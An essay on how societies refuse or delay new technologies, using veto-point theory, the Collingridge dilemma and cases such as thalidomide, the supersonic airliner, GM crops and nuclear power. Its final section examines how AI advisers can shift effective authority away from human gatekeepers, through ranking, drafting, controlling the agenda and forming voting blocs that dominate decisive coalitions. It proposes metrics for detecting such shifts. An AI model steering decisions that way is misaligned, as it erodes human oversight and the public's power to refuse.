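# AI advice in decisions about new technology, and society's power to refuse

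## How technologies spread, and where they can be stopped

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first use to general use, and it depends on many decisions. A company decides to sell a product, a regulator permits it, a committee of engineers agrees on how it will connect to other equipment, and hospitals or households buy it. At most of these steps, somebody has the right to refuse. Societies have used that right to slow some technologies, reshape others and occasionally reject one.

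The people who make these decisions increasingly work from summaries, rankings and drafts prepared by AI systems. The worry is that they could keep the legal right to refuse a technology but rely on the AI's judgment about whether to do so.

### Diffusion as a sum of decisions

Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983; first edition 1962) treats diffusion as a form of communication, in which word of a new idea gradually passes between members of a society. Economists tend to focus on adoption choices instead. In *Adoption of New Technology* (2003), Hall and Khan describe how each household or firm weighs what it would gain from a new technology against the cost of switching, and how these choices together determine the rate of diffusion.

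The number of people using a new technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. One explanation is that people value the technology differently, so as its price falls, the keenest buy first, the large middle group follows and the reluctant come last. Another is that people hear about it from their neighbours, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows once few people are left to tell.

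A buyer who declines a technology today can still adopt it next year, so Hall and Khan describe the choice as one between adopting now and deferring. They note that waiting has value when the benefits are uncertain and the buyer cannot recover the cost. Those sunk costs also explain why adopters rarely go back. Having already paid for the machine and the training, they would lose the benefit and recover nothing. The decision before adoption therefore matters far more than any decision after it.

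Many users do not choose for themselves. *Investigating the roots of successful IT adoption processes*, a study of nursing directors and chief information officers in hospitals, distinguishes choices that depend on someone else's earlier decision, choices a group makes together, and choices superiors impose. Such decisions are numerous even in a narrow field. In *The sources and types of innovation knowledge in technology adoption decisions*, Kyratsis, Ahmad and Holmes (2011) mapped 38 decisions about infection control in 12 NHS trusts in England over fourteen months.

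Payers and regulators also affect how quickly a technology spreads, sometimes without forbidding anything. Laurence Baker, whose work Hall and Khan review, found that American hospitals were less likely to install MRI scanners where health maintenance organisations, insurers that watch costs closely, held more of the market. Regulation can also speed adoption. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board limited price competition between airlines in the mid-twentieth century, the airlines competed by buying new aircraft.

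The economic historian Joel Mokyr writes in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997) that in most economies, some institution outside the market has had to "approve, license, or provide some other imprimatur" before firms could change how they produce. He adds that profitability alone was almost never enough in the past.

### Veto points and veto players

The vocabulary for this kind of permission comes from the study of lawmaking. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, tried to explain why Sweden, France and Switzerland had such different health systems by 1970. As late as 1929, all three governments did no more than subsidise voluntary insurance, and doctors in all three countries later fought government control of their fees and working conditions. Swedish doctors lost the most, even though they seemed the strongest. They were the scarcest of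 the three groups, and well over nine in ten belonged to their association.

Immergut argues that a law needs agreement at several stages: in the cabinet, in parliament and sometimes among the voters. A veto point is a stage at which someone can overturn what was agreed earlier. Doctors won where there was a veto point and they could reach the people who made the decision there. In Sweden a stable Social Democratic majority in parliament passed nearly everything the cabinet proposed. In France doctors sat in several of the parties that shaky coalitions needed, and they blocked fee controls until the constitution of 1958 removed this veto point by allowing the government to legislate by decree. The government imposed the controls within two years, although the doctors had not become weaker.

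Whoever holds a veto point can refuse, delay, or agree with conditions attached. Swiss health policy after the Second World War includes examples of all three, because any group that collected enough signatures could force a referendum on a new law.

- **Refusal.** In 1949 voters threw out a law on tuberculosis screening and compulsory insurance for low earners. One chamber of parliament had passed it unanimously and the other with three votes missing.
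- **Delay.** In 1954 the social insurance department drew up a plan for maternity insurance and limits on doctors' fees, then withdrew it when consultations showed the interest groups too divided. The prospect of a referendum was enough.
- **Conditions.** In 1961 the government tried again with little more than higher subsidies. Doctors extracted the right to charge richer patients more. Chiropractors, who had gathered nearly 400,000 signatures on a petition, got their treatments covered over the doctors' protests.

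Delay can turn into refusal without anyone deciding to refuse. Maternity insurance, which Switzerland had debated since 1945, dropped out of the reform.

George Tsebelis shifted attention from the place to the person. A veto player, for Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, is an individual or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, such as the US Senate or a party in a governing coalition. Let A₁ be the set of proposals that the first player prefers to the status quo, A₂ the same for the second, and so on. The changes that can pass are those in the overlap, which Tsebelis calls the winset:

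W = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Adding a veto player can shrink this overlap or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. The overlap is also smaller when the players' positions are far apart. The agenda setter, the player who makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, will pick the option within the overlap that it likes best.

Both ideas apply to technologies as well as laws, with some adjustment. A veto point is any step at which a person or body can stop a technology, delay it or put conditions on it, and a gatekeeper is whoever makes that decision. The main difference is what happens by default. If legislators cannot agree, the old law stays in force, but if gatekeepers do nothing, the result depends on the rules. A medical device that needs approval stays off the market, while a phone app that needs none keeps spreading. Some decisions also apply more widely than others. A hospital that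 declines a product, for example, binds only itself.

A veto point can exist in law but block nothing in practice. Conservatives had long used Sweden's upper house to block legislation, but after the 1932 election it helped keep the Social Democrats in power. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, argues that an opposition's ability to block a government through veto points depends on how stable the parties' relations are with each other and with voters.

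Second, a veto is weak evidence about the merits of what was refused. According to Ganghof (2003), studies of veto players share the assumption that whoever has a veto will use it to further their own interests. The Swiss doctors and chiropractors fit that description well. Mokyr finds the same pattern in the history of technology, where established producers have often fought inventions that threatened their livelihoods.

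Fewer vetoes are not necessarily better. Tsebelis sensibly takes no side, because people will want more veto players if they like the status quo and fewer if they don't. Mokyr thinks some resistance would have helped the American aircraft industry after the First World War, when constant changes of model probably held back a cheap standard plane. Refusals are also more common than they look. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), lists dozens of technologies that governments or firms delayed or dropped, and suggests that people underestimate the number because unbuilt technologies leave so little trace.

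### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of why it is hard to decide when to refuse a new technology. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), a young technology can still be controlled, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes Collingridge's own wording of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

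The economics of diffusion explains why a technology gets harder to control as it spreads. Adopters have made investments they can't recover. Some products, like the telephone, become more valuable to each user as others join, which makes it unattractive for one user to quit while the others stay. Firms and workers come to depend on the technology and defend it. Collingridge called this state entrenchment and described one way planners can cause it. They expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand grows as forecast, so the forecast looks right and the alternatives are never tried.

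An early veto is therefore easy to carry out but rests largely on guesswork. By the time there is evidence, a veto has to undo other people's investments. Delay helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and many harms show up only in use, which is the best argument for approval with conditions. A limited release, or a licence that lapses unless a follow-up study goes well, lets a gatekeeper collect evidence while the decision is still easy to reverse. Collingridge similarly advised decision-makers to keep several options open and to favour those with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Small units with modest fixed costs do better on this measure than giant irrigation schemes and nuclear plants.

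He also wrote, in 1992, that learning by trial and error requires "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide which groups count as affected, or how the weaker ones would get real influence.

Regulators have managed to control some technologies, which the dilemma, taken literally, makes impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. If a new engine emits chemicals that scientists already understand, regulators can act before it does damage. Control can also work after a technology has spread. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, though this counts as success only where the damage in between was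 reversible. The article finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond to the technology, and where the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities.

### A home sensor, from laboratory to general use

A hypothetical product can show where someone could block a new technology. Suppose a university laboratory builds an adhesive patch that records heartbeat and breathing overnight, with software that warns a nurse when a patient's heart failure is getting worse. A small company licenses the design and wants to get the patch into every home that needs one.

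The patch has to send its readings to hospital record systems, so the company first takes its data format to a standards committee of manufacturers, hospitals and technical experts. The committee may adopt the format, leave it out of the standard, or accept it on condition that the patch encrypts everything it sends. If the committee leaves it out, each hospital will have to pay for a custom connection, which few will do.

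Next the company submits the results of a 400-patient trial to the medical regulator. The regulator can reject the application or ask for a second trial, which might add a year. It can also approve the patch only for adults already diagnosed with heart failure, and require the company to report every missed alarm.

Even after approval, the company can decide not to sell the patch. Before the rollout (the product's release to users), managers hold a launch review with their engineers, lawyers and safety staff. These people know the patch better than any outsider, and they know that a competitor is a few months behind. They might cancel the rollout, postpone it, or start with 500 homes.

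A regional health service then decides whether to pay for the patch. It may want a lower price, or a clause that bars the company from selling the readings. Because the service buys in bulk, the company may find it simpler to give every customer the same terms. Doctors then decide whether to prescribe the patch, and patients may decide not to wear it.

| Veto point | Gatekeeper | What a refusal stops | If nobody acts |
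|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Standards committee | Easy connection to other equipment | The company can still sell the patch with its own format |
| Approval | Medical regulator | Legal sale in that country | The patch stays off the market |
| Launch review | The company's managers | Release anywhere | Company rules decide: the launch waits or goes ahead on schedule |
| Public purchase | Health service | Use at that buyer's expense | No contract, though private sales continue |

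The patch could cause two kinds of harm. Its battery might burn the skin, but engineers know how to test for that, and any of the first three gatekeepers could catch it before the patch goes on sale. Life insurers might also start asking customers for their nightly readings. That harm depends on how other people respond to the patch, and it may not become visible until 200,000 homes have one. By then nurses will have rearranged their rounds to rely on the alarms, and if a regulator withdrew approval, patients would be worse off than before the patch was introduced. If its contract had the right clause, the health service could stop the data from being shared and keep the patch.

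The overlap that Tsebelis describes also applies to details, such as how long a company stores readings. Suppose the regulator requires at least 30 days, so that investigators can study accidents. The health service wants at least 60, for its doctors, and the company's privacy lawyer will accept no more than 90. Any period from 60 to 90 days can pass, but if another gatekeeper set a limit of 45, none could. The product manager, who wants as much data as possible, writes 90 into the proposal and everyone signs. If the privacy lawyer had drafted it, the figure would probably have been 60, even with the same gatekeepers holding the same vetoes.

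## What past refusals achieved and what they cost

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, and in 1971 Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner. European governments delayed genetically modified (GM) crops for several years without passing a law to do so. American nuclear power stalled after the 1970s, although regulators rarely rejected a plant. The four cases differ in who refused, what they knew, and how sure anyone can be that the refusal mattered.

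### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal started selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. Doctors found that it also relieved morning sickness, and it went on sale in 46 countries, advertised as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history and effects. In September 1960 the firm William S. Merrell applied to the FDA to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. In reminiscences that the FDA later published, she recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy start.

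Companies at that time had to show only that a drug was safe, and approval was automatic unless the FDA objected within sixty days. Reviewers could hold a drug back by calling the application incomplete and listing the deficiencies. The chemist Lee Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist Jiro Oyama pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, which might explain why it looked so harmless in them. Their colleague Kelsey thought many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were testimonials rather than studies. In November 1960 the agency called the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day clock, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

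The extra time mattered because early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful, possibly permanent nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for long periods. Merrell had not mentioned it. Kelsey asked for more data and wondered what a drug that could injure an adult's nerves within months might do to a fetus over a whole pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. Warsh (2018) recounts in *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science* that the company offered to print a warning on the label, and that its representatives telephoned as often as three times a week and complained to Kelsey's superiors. Warsh stresses that a team of specialists vetted the drug, although newspapers later portrayed Kelsey as a lone heroine.

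On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide because of reports of birth defects. *Thalidomide-Revisited* puts the number of children harmed worldwide at more than 10,000. The FDA learned of about seventeen in the United States, roughly half of them born to women who got the pills abroad. The reports of birth defects surprised Kelsey, who said her objections had been "really on theoretical grounds", because Merrell had no evidence that the drug was safe. She could refuse at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, before anyone had demonstrated the harm, because the company carried the burden of proof.

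But her veto covered only sales. Merrell had given pills to more than 1,200 American doctors, supposedly for trials, and had told some of them not to bother much about records. The FDA knew of thirty or forty of these doctors. When the news came from Germany, Merrell wrote to just 37, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Most Americans first heard of the danger in July 1962, from *The Washington Post*. The story revived a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing for years, and Congress passed it unanimously. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, inform the FDA before testing it on people, and ensure that patients consented. The law also ended automatic approval, so a drug stayed off the market if the agency did nothing.

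### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to building a passenger plane faster than Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. He also named three problems that might justify stopping: technical obstacles that engineers could not overcome, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. A sonic boom is the explosive noise that people hear along a supersonic plane's whole route, in a strip tens of miles wide. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, describes how all three problems arose while the project continued.

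Kennedy's proposal limited the sonic boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruising speed, and compared a boom of 2.5 pounds to thunder at close range. By 1969 Boeing's design weighed more than twice the original target, and engineers expected booms of 2 pounds in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, had exposed Oklahoma City to weaker booms, averaging 1.3 pounds, eight times a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 per cent of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. Yet each time Boeing missed a specification, the FAA relaxed it.

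President Nixon ordered two reviews of the planned American supersonic airliner in 1969. Working panels of a committee of senior officials returned highly unfavourable reports, and a group of technical experts that included the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the project anyway, and his administration tried to keep the reviews confidential. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had opposed the plane in writing, but after the decision he told a congressman "I am a soldier" and defended the project.

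Congress could have cut off the funding at any time, but for years it approved the money by large margins. Senators from Boeing's home state chaired important committees and could return favours. Even after Representative Henry Reuss got the committee's documents released, the next vote hardly changed.

The pressure came from outside government. William Shurcliff, who helped run a particle accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with a biologist in 1967, and spent his evenings and weekends sending newspapers maps of the areas that would hear the booms. Garwin testified that one supersonic plane would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. George Eads, a young economist, calculated that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the plane than they got back in contracts. *The Great Boomdoggle*, by the historian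 David Suisman, divides the campaign into three phases, the first largely the work of one Swedish engineer. Suisman argues that the booms were the key to the opposition's victory.

In 1970 the House approved funding for the supersonic transport (SST) by four votes, but the Senate rejected it in December. The following March the House voted 217 to 204 to cut $134 million for the prototypes, as the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) records. The Senate then refused, 51 to 46, to restore the money. Nixon lost the votes of 17 Republicans, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. In May the House reversed its decision, and Nixon congratulated it in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, but the Senate did not follow. By then the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the project.

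### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Under the European Union's rules of 1990, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied through one member state. If another state objected, representatives of all the states voted, and approval needed a weighted majority. If they could not agree, the decision went to ministers, and if the ministers did not act within three months, the European Commission had to decide. In January 1997 the Commission used this procedure to approve an insect-resistant maize that only France had supported. Less than a year earlier, the British government had conceded, after long denials, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, and many Europeans no longer trusted official assurances about food.

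The last approvals of GM products came in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any more until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The five held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. A deadlock passed the decision to the Commission, which could legally still approve products. But the Commission did not want to override most of Europe's governments again, and it left applications unanswered.

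The EU's own scientific committees had judged several of these products safe. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay". The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. By then the five governments had largely got what they asked for. The EU adopted labelling and tracing rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in May 2004, starting with a sweetcorn for import.

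The effects lasted much longer than the halt. Supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own brands. Two decades later, European farmers still grew only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. American officials estimated the loss in maize exports at around $300 million a year. Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed because it had approved the soya in 1996.

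### American nuclear power

In the early 1970s American utilities were ordering dozens of reactors a year. Each needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, issued these until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the regulator paused licensing and ordered changes, including to plants already half built. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

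State and local governments were more willing to refuse. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely if the Shoreham plant had an accident, and refused to take part in emergency planning. By then the owner had nearly finished the plant, whose cost reached about $6 billion. Shoreham closed without selling power commercially, but the veto came too late to spare local electricity customers, who paid for the plant for decades.

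Pielke shows in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American nuclear output has stayed flat since 2000, while generation from natural gas has more than tripled. New reactors did start up at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, but about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate.

### Would they have failed anyway?

A sceptic can say that weak technology or high costs would have stopped these projects without a veto. The sceptic has a good case that the airliner was a poor product. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. The plane would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747. Concorde reached the market, but only the British and French state airlines bought it, and it made its last flight in 2003.

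Poor economics did not stop either supersonic airliner project, because governments were paying. Britain and France built Concorde despite its commercial prospects, and the United States would probably have built its own plane if the Senate had not voted it down. Congress deprived travellers of very little, and it prevented further public spending and a good deal of noise. The FAA's 1972 ban on commercial sonic booms over land also applied to planes that private companies might want to build. That ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it.

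Nuclear power is harder to judge. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies past responses to powerful technologies, attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight. His *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) summarises case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Until about 1970, the cost per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of total nuclear capacity, as usually happens with a new technology. Then costs began to rise, much more steeply in the United States than in France. Roger Pielke (2026) compares the United States with China, whose nuclear output grew by almost 800 per cent in two decades, and concludes that the rise in American costs was a policy choice. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* rejects the usual alternative explanation, that American utilities built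 too many different designs.

Regulation alone does not explain the timing of nuclear power's decline. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years before Three Mile Island. They had ordered them when demand for electricity was doubling every decade, but after the 1973 oil shock demand grew far more slowly and interest rates climbed. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* calls the decline "chiefly a story of unfavorable economics and poor regulation" and plays down public opposition. Even AIER (2026), a free-market institute that wants government out of the industry, blames technological complexity as well as policy. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the rise in American plants' costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Those soft costs came partly from safety rules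 and partly from bad management.

Regulation and economics are also difficult to separate, because delay itself costs money. Suppose a utility has borrowed $5 billion at 10 per cent for a plant that is ready to run, and has to wait two more years for its licence. The extra interest comes to about $1 billion:

5 × (1.10² − 1) = 1.05

A regulator can therefore make a plant unaffordable without rejecting it, much as Swiss maternity insurance failed because of delay. Most likely, slow demand ended the rush of orders in the 1970s, and regulation then did much to keep reactors too expensive to order again. That makes nuclear power an example of accumulated conditions more than of deliberate refusal.

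### What a working veto point needs

Kelsey could refuse for five reasons. The law gave her authority over sales, and she could gain time by restarting the review clock. She had information from the British journal that was independent of the applicant. Her colleagues could judge the chemistry and the animal tests. And she was willing to say no to people who kept telephoning her boss.

| | Thalidomide | Supersonic airliner | GM crops | US nuclear power |
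|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Over sales, but not over trial samples | Congress controlled the money | Five states could prevent a majority, but the Commission could still approve | Federal licences, plus some state and local powers |
| Time | Sixty days, renewable | A new chance at each budget vote | Deadlines that nobody enforced | Years, at the builder's expense |
| Independent information | A medical journal | Government reviews and outside scientists | Scientific committees, often favourable to the crops | Experience from running plants and from accidents |
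| Able staff | Chemist, pharmacologist and doctor | Expert panels, then volunteers | Expert committees | A large technical agency |
| Willingness | Present from the start | Absent in the White House; late in Congress | Strong | Strong for new requirements, weak for outright refusal |

The airliner case shows that no single body needs to have all five. The White House had excellent advice but would not act on it, while Congress had the authority to act but saw little of the advice until outsiders and a few dissenting officials supplied it. This worked, but it took years and relied on people like Shurcliff having free evenings and on Garwin being willing to testify after the government had withheld his panel's report.

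The thalidomide case shows that a gatekeeper also has to know where a product has already been distributed. Kelsey met every condition on the list, but women still took the drug because she did not know that Merrell had sent it to doctors across the country. To address this, the 1962 law required companies to report trials before starting them.

The European halt shows that the list can help predict whether a refusal will hold, but not whether it is wise. The five governments had the votes, the patience and the will, and they held out against much of their own scientific advice. People who think the advice was right will conclude that this veto point worked badly, while those who think the public may refuse a food for reasons other than toxicity will conclude that it worked well.

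Nuclear power fits the five conditions least well. The regulator had authority, time and plenty of engineers, and it approved most of what it reviewed. Construction stopped because requirements, interest costs and weak demand added up, and the five conditions do not cover that combination.

### How often societies say no

Four famous cases cannot show how common refusal is. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, although he cautioned online that many needed much more analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay describes a wide range of causes. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Most of the 31 to 38 countries that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. Treaties ended American attempts to control the weather in the Vietnam War. Maas admits that in some cases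 people dropped a technology simply because they thought it would not work or would cost too much.

Some of his explanations are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries seem a more likely cause. There is also no matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop, so we can learn little from the 160 cases about how often refusal succeeds. And many of the cases concern only one country. France, for example, kept building reactors after American utilities had stopped ordering them.

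Heninger tries to avoid the objection about weak technology by choosing cases where somebody had a strong reason to go ahead. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), he divides countries into those that embraced nuclear power, those that rejected it and those whose complicated rules made new plants prohibitively expensive. The other two studies cover geoengineering and human challenge trials.

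Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion. No regulator turned it down, but climate scientists mostly avoided the subject and activists stopped even small experiments. Opponents said nobody had shown it was safe, which was true partly because nobody could do the research. The taboo depended heavily on a few respected people. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

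In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which is faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. Ethics committees at hospitals and universities must approve such trials and seldom do. Korzekwa counts at least 60 trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018. The first one for a covid vaccine took place after several vaccines had been approved through conventional trials.

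These studies still leave room for doubt, because an action can benefit the world without profiting whoever would have to take it. Pfizer might have earned little extra by selling its vaccine a month sooner, and no company gets paid for cooling the planet. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show real resistance to temptation.

### The price of caution

Delay costs lives when the product would have saved them. Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a regulator is considering another year of tests. If the tests might reveal a disaster that would otherwise kill 10,000 people, the year is worth waiting only if the chance of such a disaster is above one in ten:

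p × 10,000 > 1,000, so p > 0.1

The harm of delaying thalidomide was easy to weigh against the risks of approving it. Other sleeping pills existed, and Merrell was mostly anxious about missing the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best. Its strongest argument was that people could easily kill themselves with barbiturates but not with thalidomide. Kelsey saw some truth in this but still thought the unknown risks outweighed it. Delay does much more harm with most drugs that treat a deadly disease.

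The 1962 law applied to all new drugs. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, describes how the FDA weighed the risk of approving unsafe drugs against the risk of delaying cures, and chose to rely on rigorous, costly testing before sale. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from around forty a year before the law to around sixteen afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. His critics replied that the law could not account for the whole decline, because it had started before 1962 and also happened in other countries. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It also notes, as a problem for animal testing, that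 thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most.

A later reform provides better evidence. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that allow the FDA to hire more reviewers, in return for decisions by a set date. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when it blamed the reform for every death from drugs that the agency later withdrew, it put the loss at 56,000 years of life. The FDA got faster mainly by adding staff, without dropping its demand for evidence, which suggests that some of the harm people blame on caution comes from applications waiting for a reviewer.

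Regulators have little reason to count such losses. Korzekwa points out that they take the blame if they approve something harmful but hear few complaints if they hold back something good. Children injured by thalidomide appeared in *Life* magazine, but people who die waiting for a drug usually don't know it exists. Korzekwa estimates that challenge trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, though that assumes manufacturers and health services could have moved just as quickly.

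The losses from refusing nuclear power depend on what utilities burn instead. Heninger estimates that countries resisting it accept net losses of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths. These figures are rough and rest on the assumption that the missing reactors would have replaced fossil fuels at a reasonable price. Germany offers a cleaner test because it shut down reactors it had already paid for. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant data to work out what replaced the reactors closed after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and found that it was mostly coal and imported electricity. They put the cost at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from deaths due to air pollution, and found that the benefit of a lower accident risk was far too small to offset this.

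Costs like these give governments a reason to weaken a veto point. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within eighteen months. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that the hurry to power data centres will distort the weighing of costs and benefits, and that regulators will end up tolerating more exposure to radiation. A deadline could save some of the interest that made earlier plants so expensive, but it also gives regulators less time to discover risks. Kelsey needed more than her first sixty days to find out about the nerve damage.

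## When advice becomes the decision

Frances Kelsey and her colleagues examined the thalidomide application by hand. Lee Geismar checked the translations, and Kelsey found the letter about nerve damage in a journal. An AI system could now do much of this work, and would probably have found the letter sooner. Whether the reviewer still makes the decision depends on how much of the work she hands over and how closely she checks the results.

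### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing part or all of a decision to another person or to an AI system. The table shows six degrees of delegation for a regulator who reviews new drugs. At the first four, the system is an AI adviser. It summarises, ranks, drafts or recommends, and a human gatekeeper decides.

| | What the AI system does | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer may never see |
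|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds documents | Reads them | A document that the search missed |
| 2 | Summarises them | Reads the summary and opens some originals | A detail that the summary left out |
| 3 | Ranks the options | Starts at the top | Whatever is near the bottom |
| 4 | Drafts the decision | Edits and signs | Good reasons for deciding the other way |
| 5 | Decides unless a person objects | Steps in occasionally | Cases that nobody picks out |
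| 6 | Decides alone | Sets the rules and checks results later | Most individual cases |

At the fourth degree, a draft has no effect until somebody signs it, but at the fifth, the advice takes effect unless somebody objects. American drug law had the same default before 1962.

The AI system's influence does not always increase from one degree to the next. A search that misses one journal letter can decide a case without anyone noticing, while an experienced reviewer may rewrite a complete draft from scratch. If an agency uses the same software for several steps, a letter that the search misses will also be missing from the summary and the draft, so a reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree.

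### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the legal or official right to decide, while effective authority is actual influence over the outcome. A minister who signs almost everything a trusted official submits has formal authority, but the official has most of the effective authority. Governments could hardly work without this arrangement, and it does little harm as long as the minister can tell when to stop approving what the official submits.

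Nobody can observe effective authority directly, but some signs can suggest that it has moved. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), would track how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. An agency could also record whether reviewers open the original documents.

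Override rates are easy to misread. Suppose an AI adviser makes recommendations on 100 applications and the reviewers reject two of them. They may have stopped thinking, or the other 98 recommendations may have been good. To find out, the agency could ask a second group of equally qualified reviewers to decide the same applications without seeing the advice. If this group departs from the AI system's recommendation 20 times, the advice changed roughly 18 decisions:

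20 − 2 = 18

That is a fair measure of how much effective authority has moved. It does not show that the decisions got worse, because the AI system may have been right in all 18 cases.

Time and reading habits are easier to interpret. A reviewer who approves a 300-page application in six minutes has not read it. Some errors are visible only in the originals. Geismar, for example, could not have caught the mistranslations from an English summary of the English version. Boudreaux cares more about the trend than about any single figure, because each step in delegation may be reasonable, yet together the steps can add up to a process in which "no human is really deciding anything".

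### Who can win a vote

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have tried to make this loss of control measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026). They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a decision whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. In the extreme case, the coalition has one member, whom social choice theorists generally call a dictator, as does *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining conflicting beliefs.

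Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways humans can lose influence. Organisations may put fewer humans in decision-making roles. They may give AI systems decision-making power of their own, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions. AI systems may also control the agenda by shaping which alternatives reach the humans.

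An invented example shows how the metrics work. Five human reviewers decide by majority whether to approve the heart-monitoring patch described earlier. Any three can win, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The agency then replaces two reviewers with AI systems that always vote together, perhaps because both run on the same underlying model. This rules out the six coalitions that include only one of the AI systems. Of the remaining four, three consist of both AI systems and one human, and the fourth consists of all three humans. The AI systems therefore need only one human's vote to win, while the humans can win without them only if all three agree.

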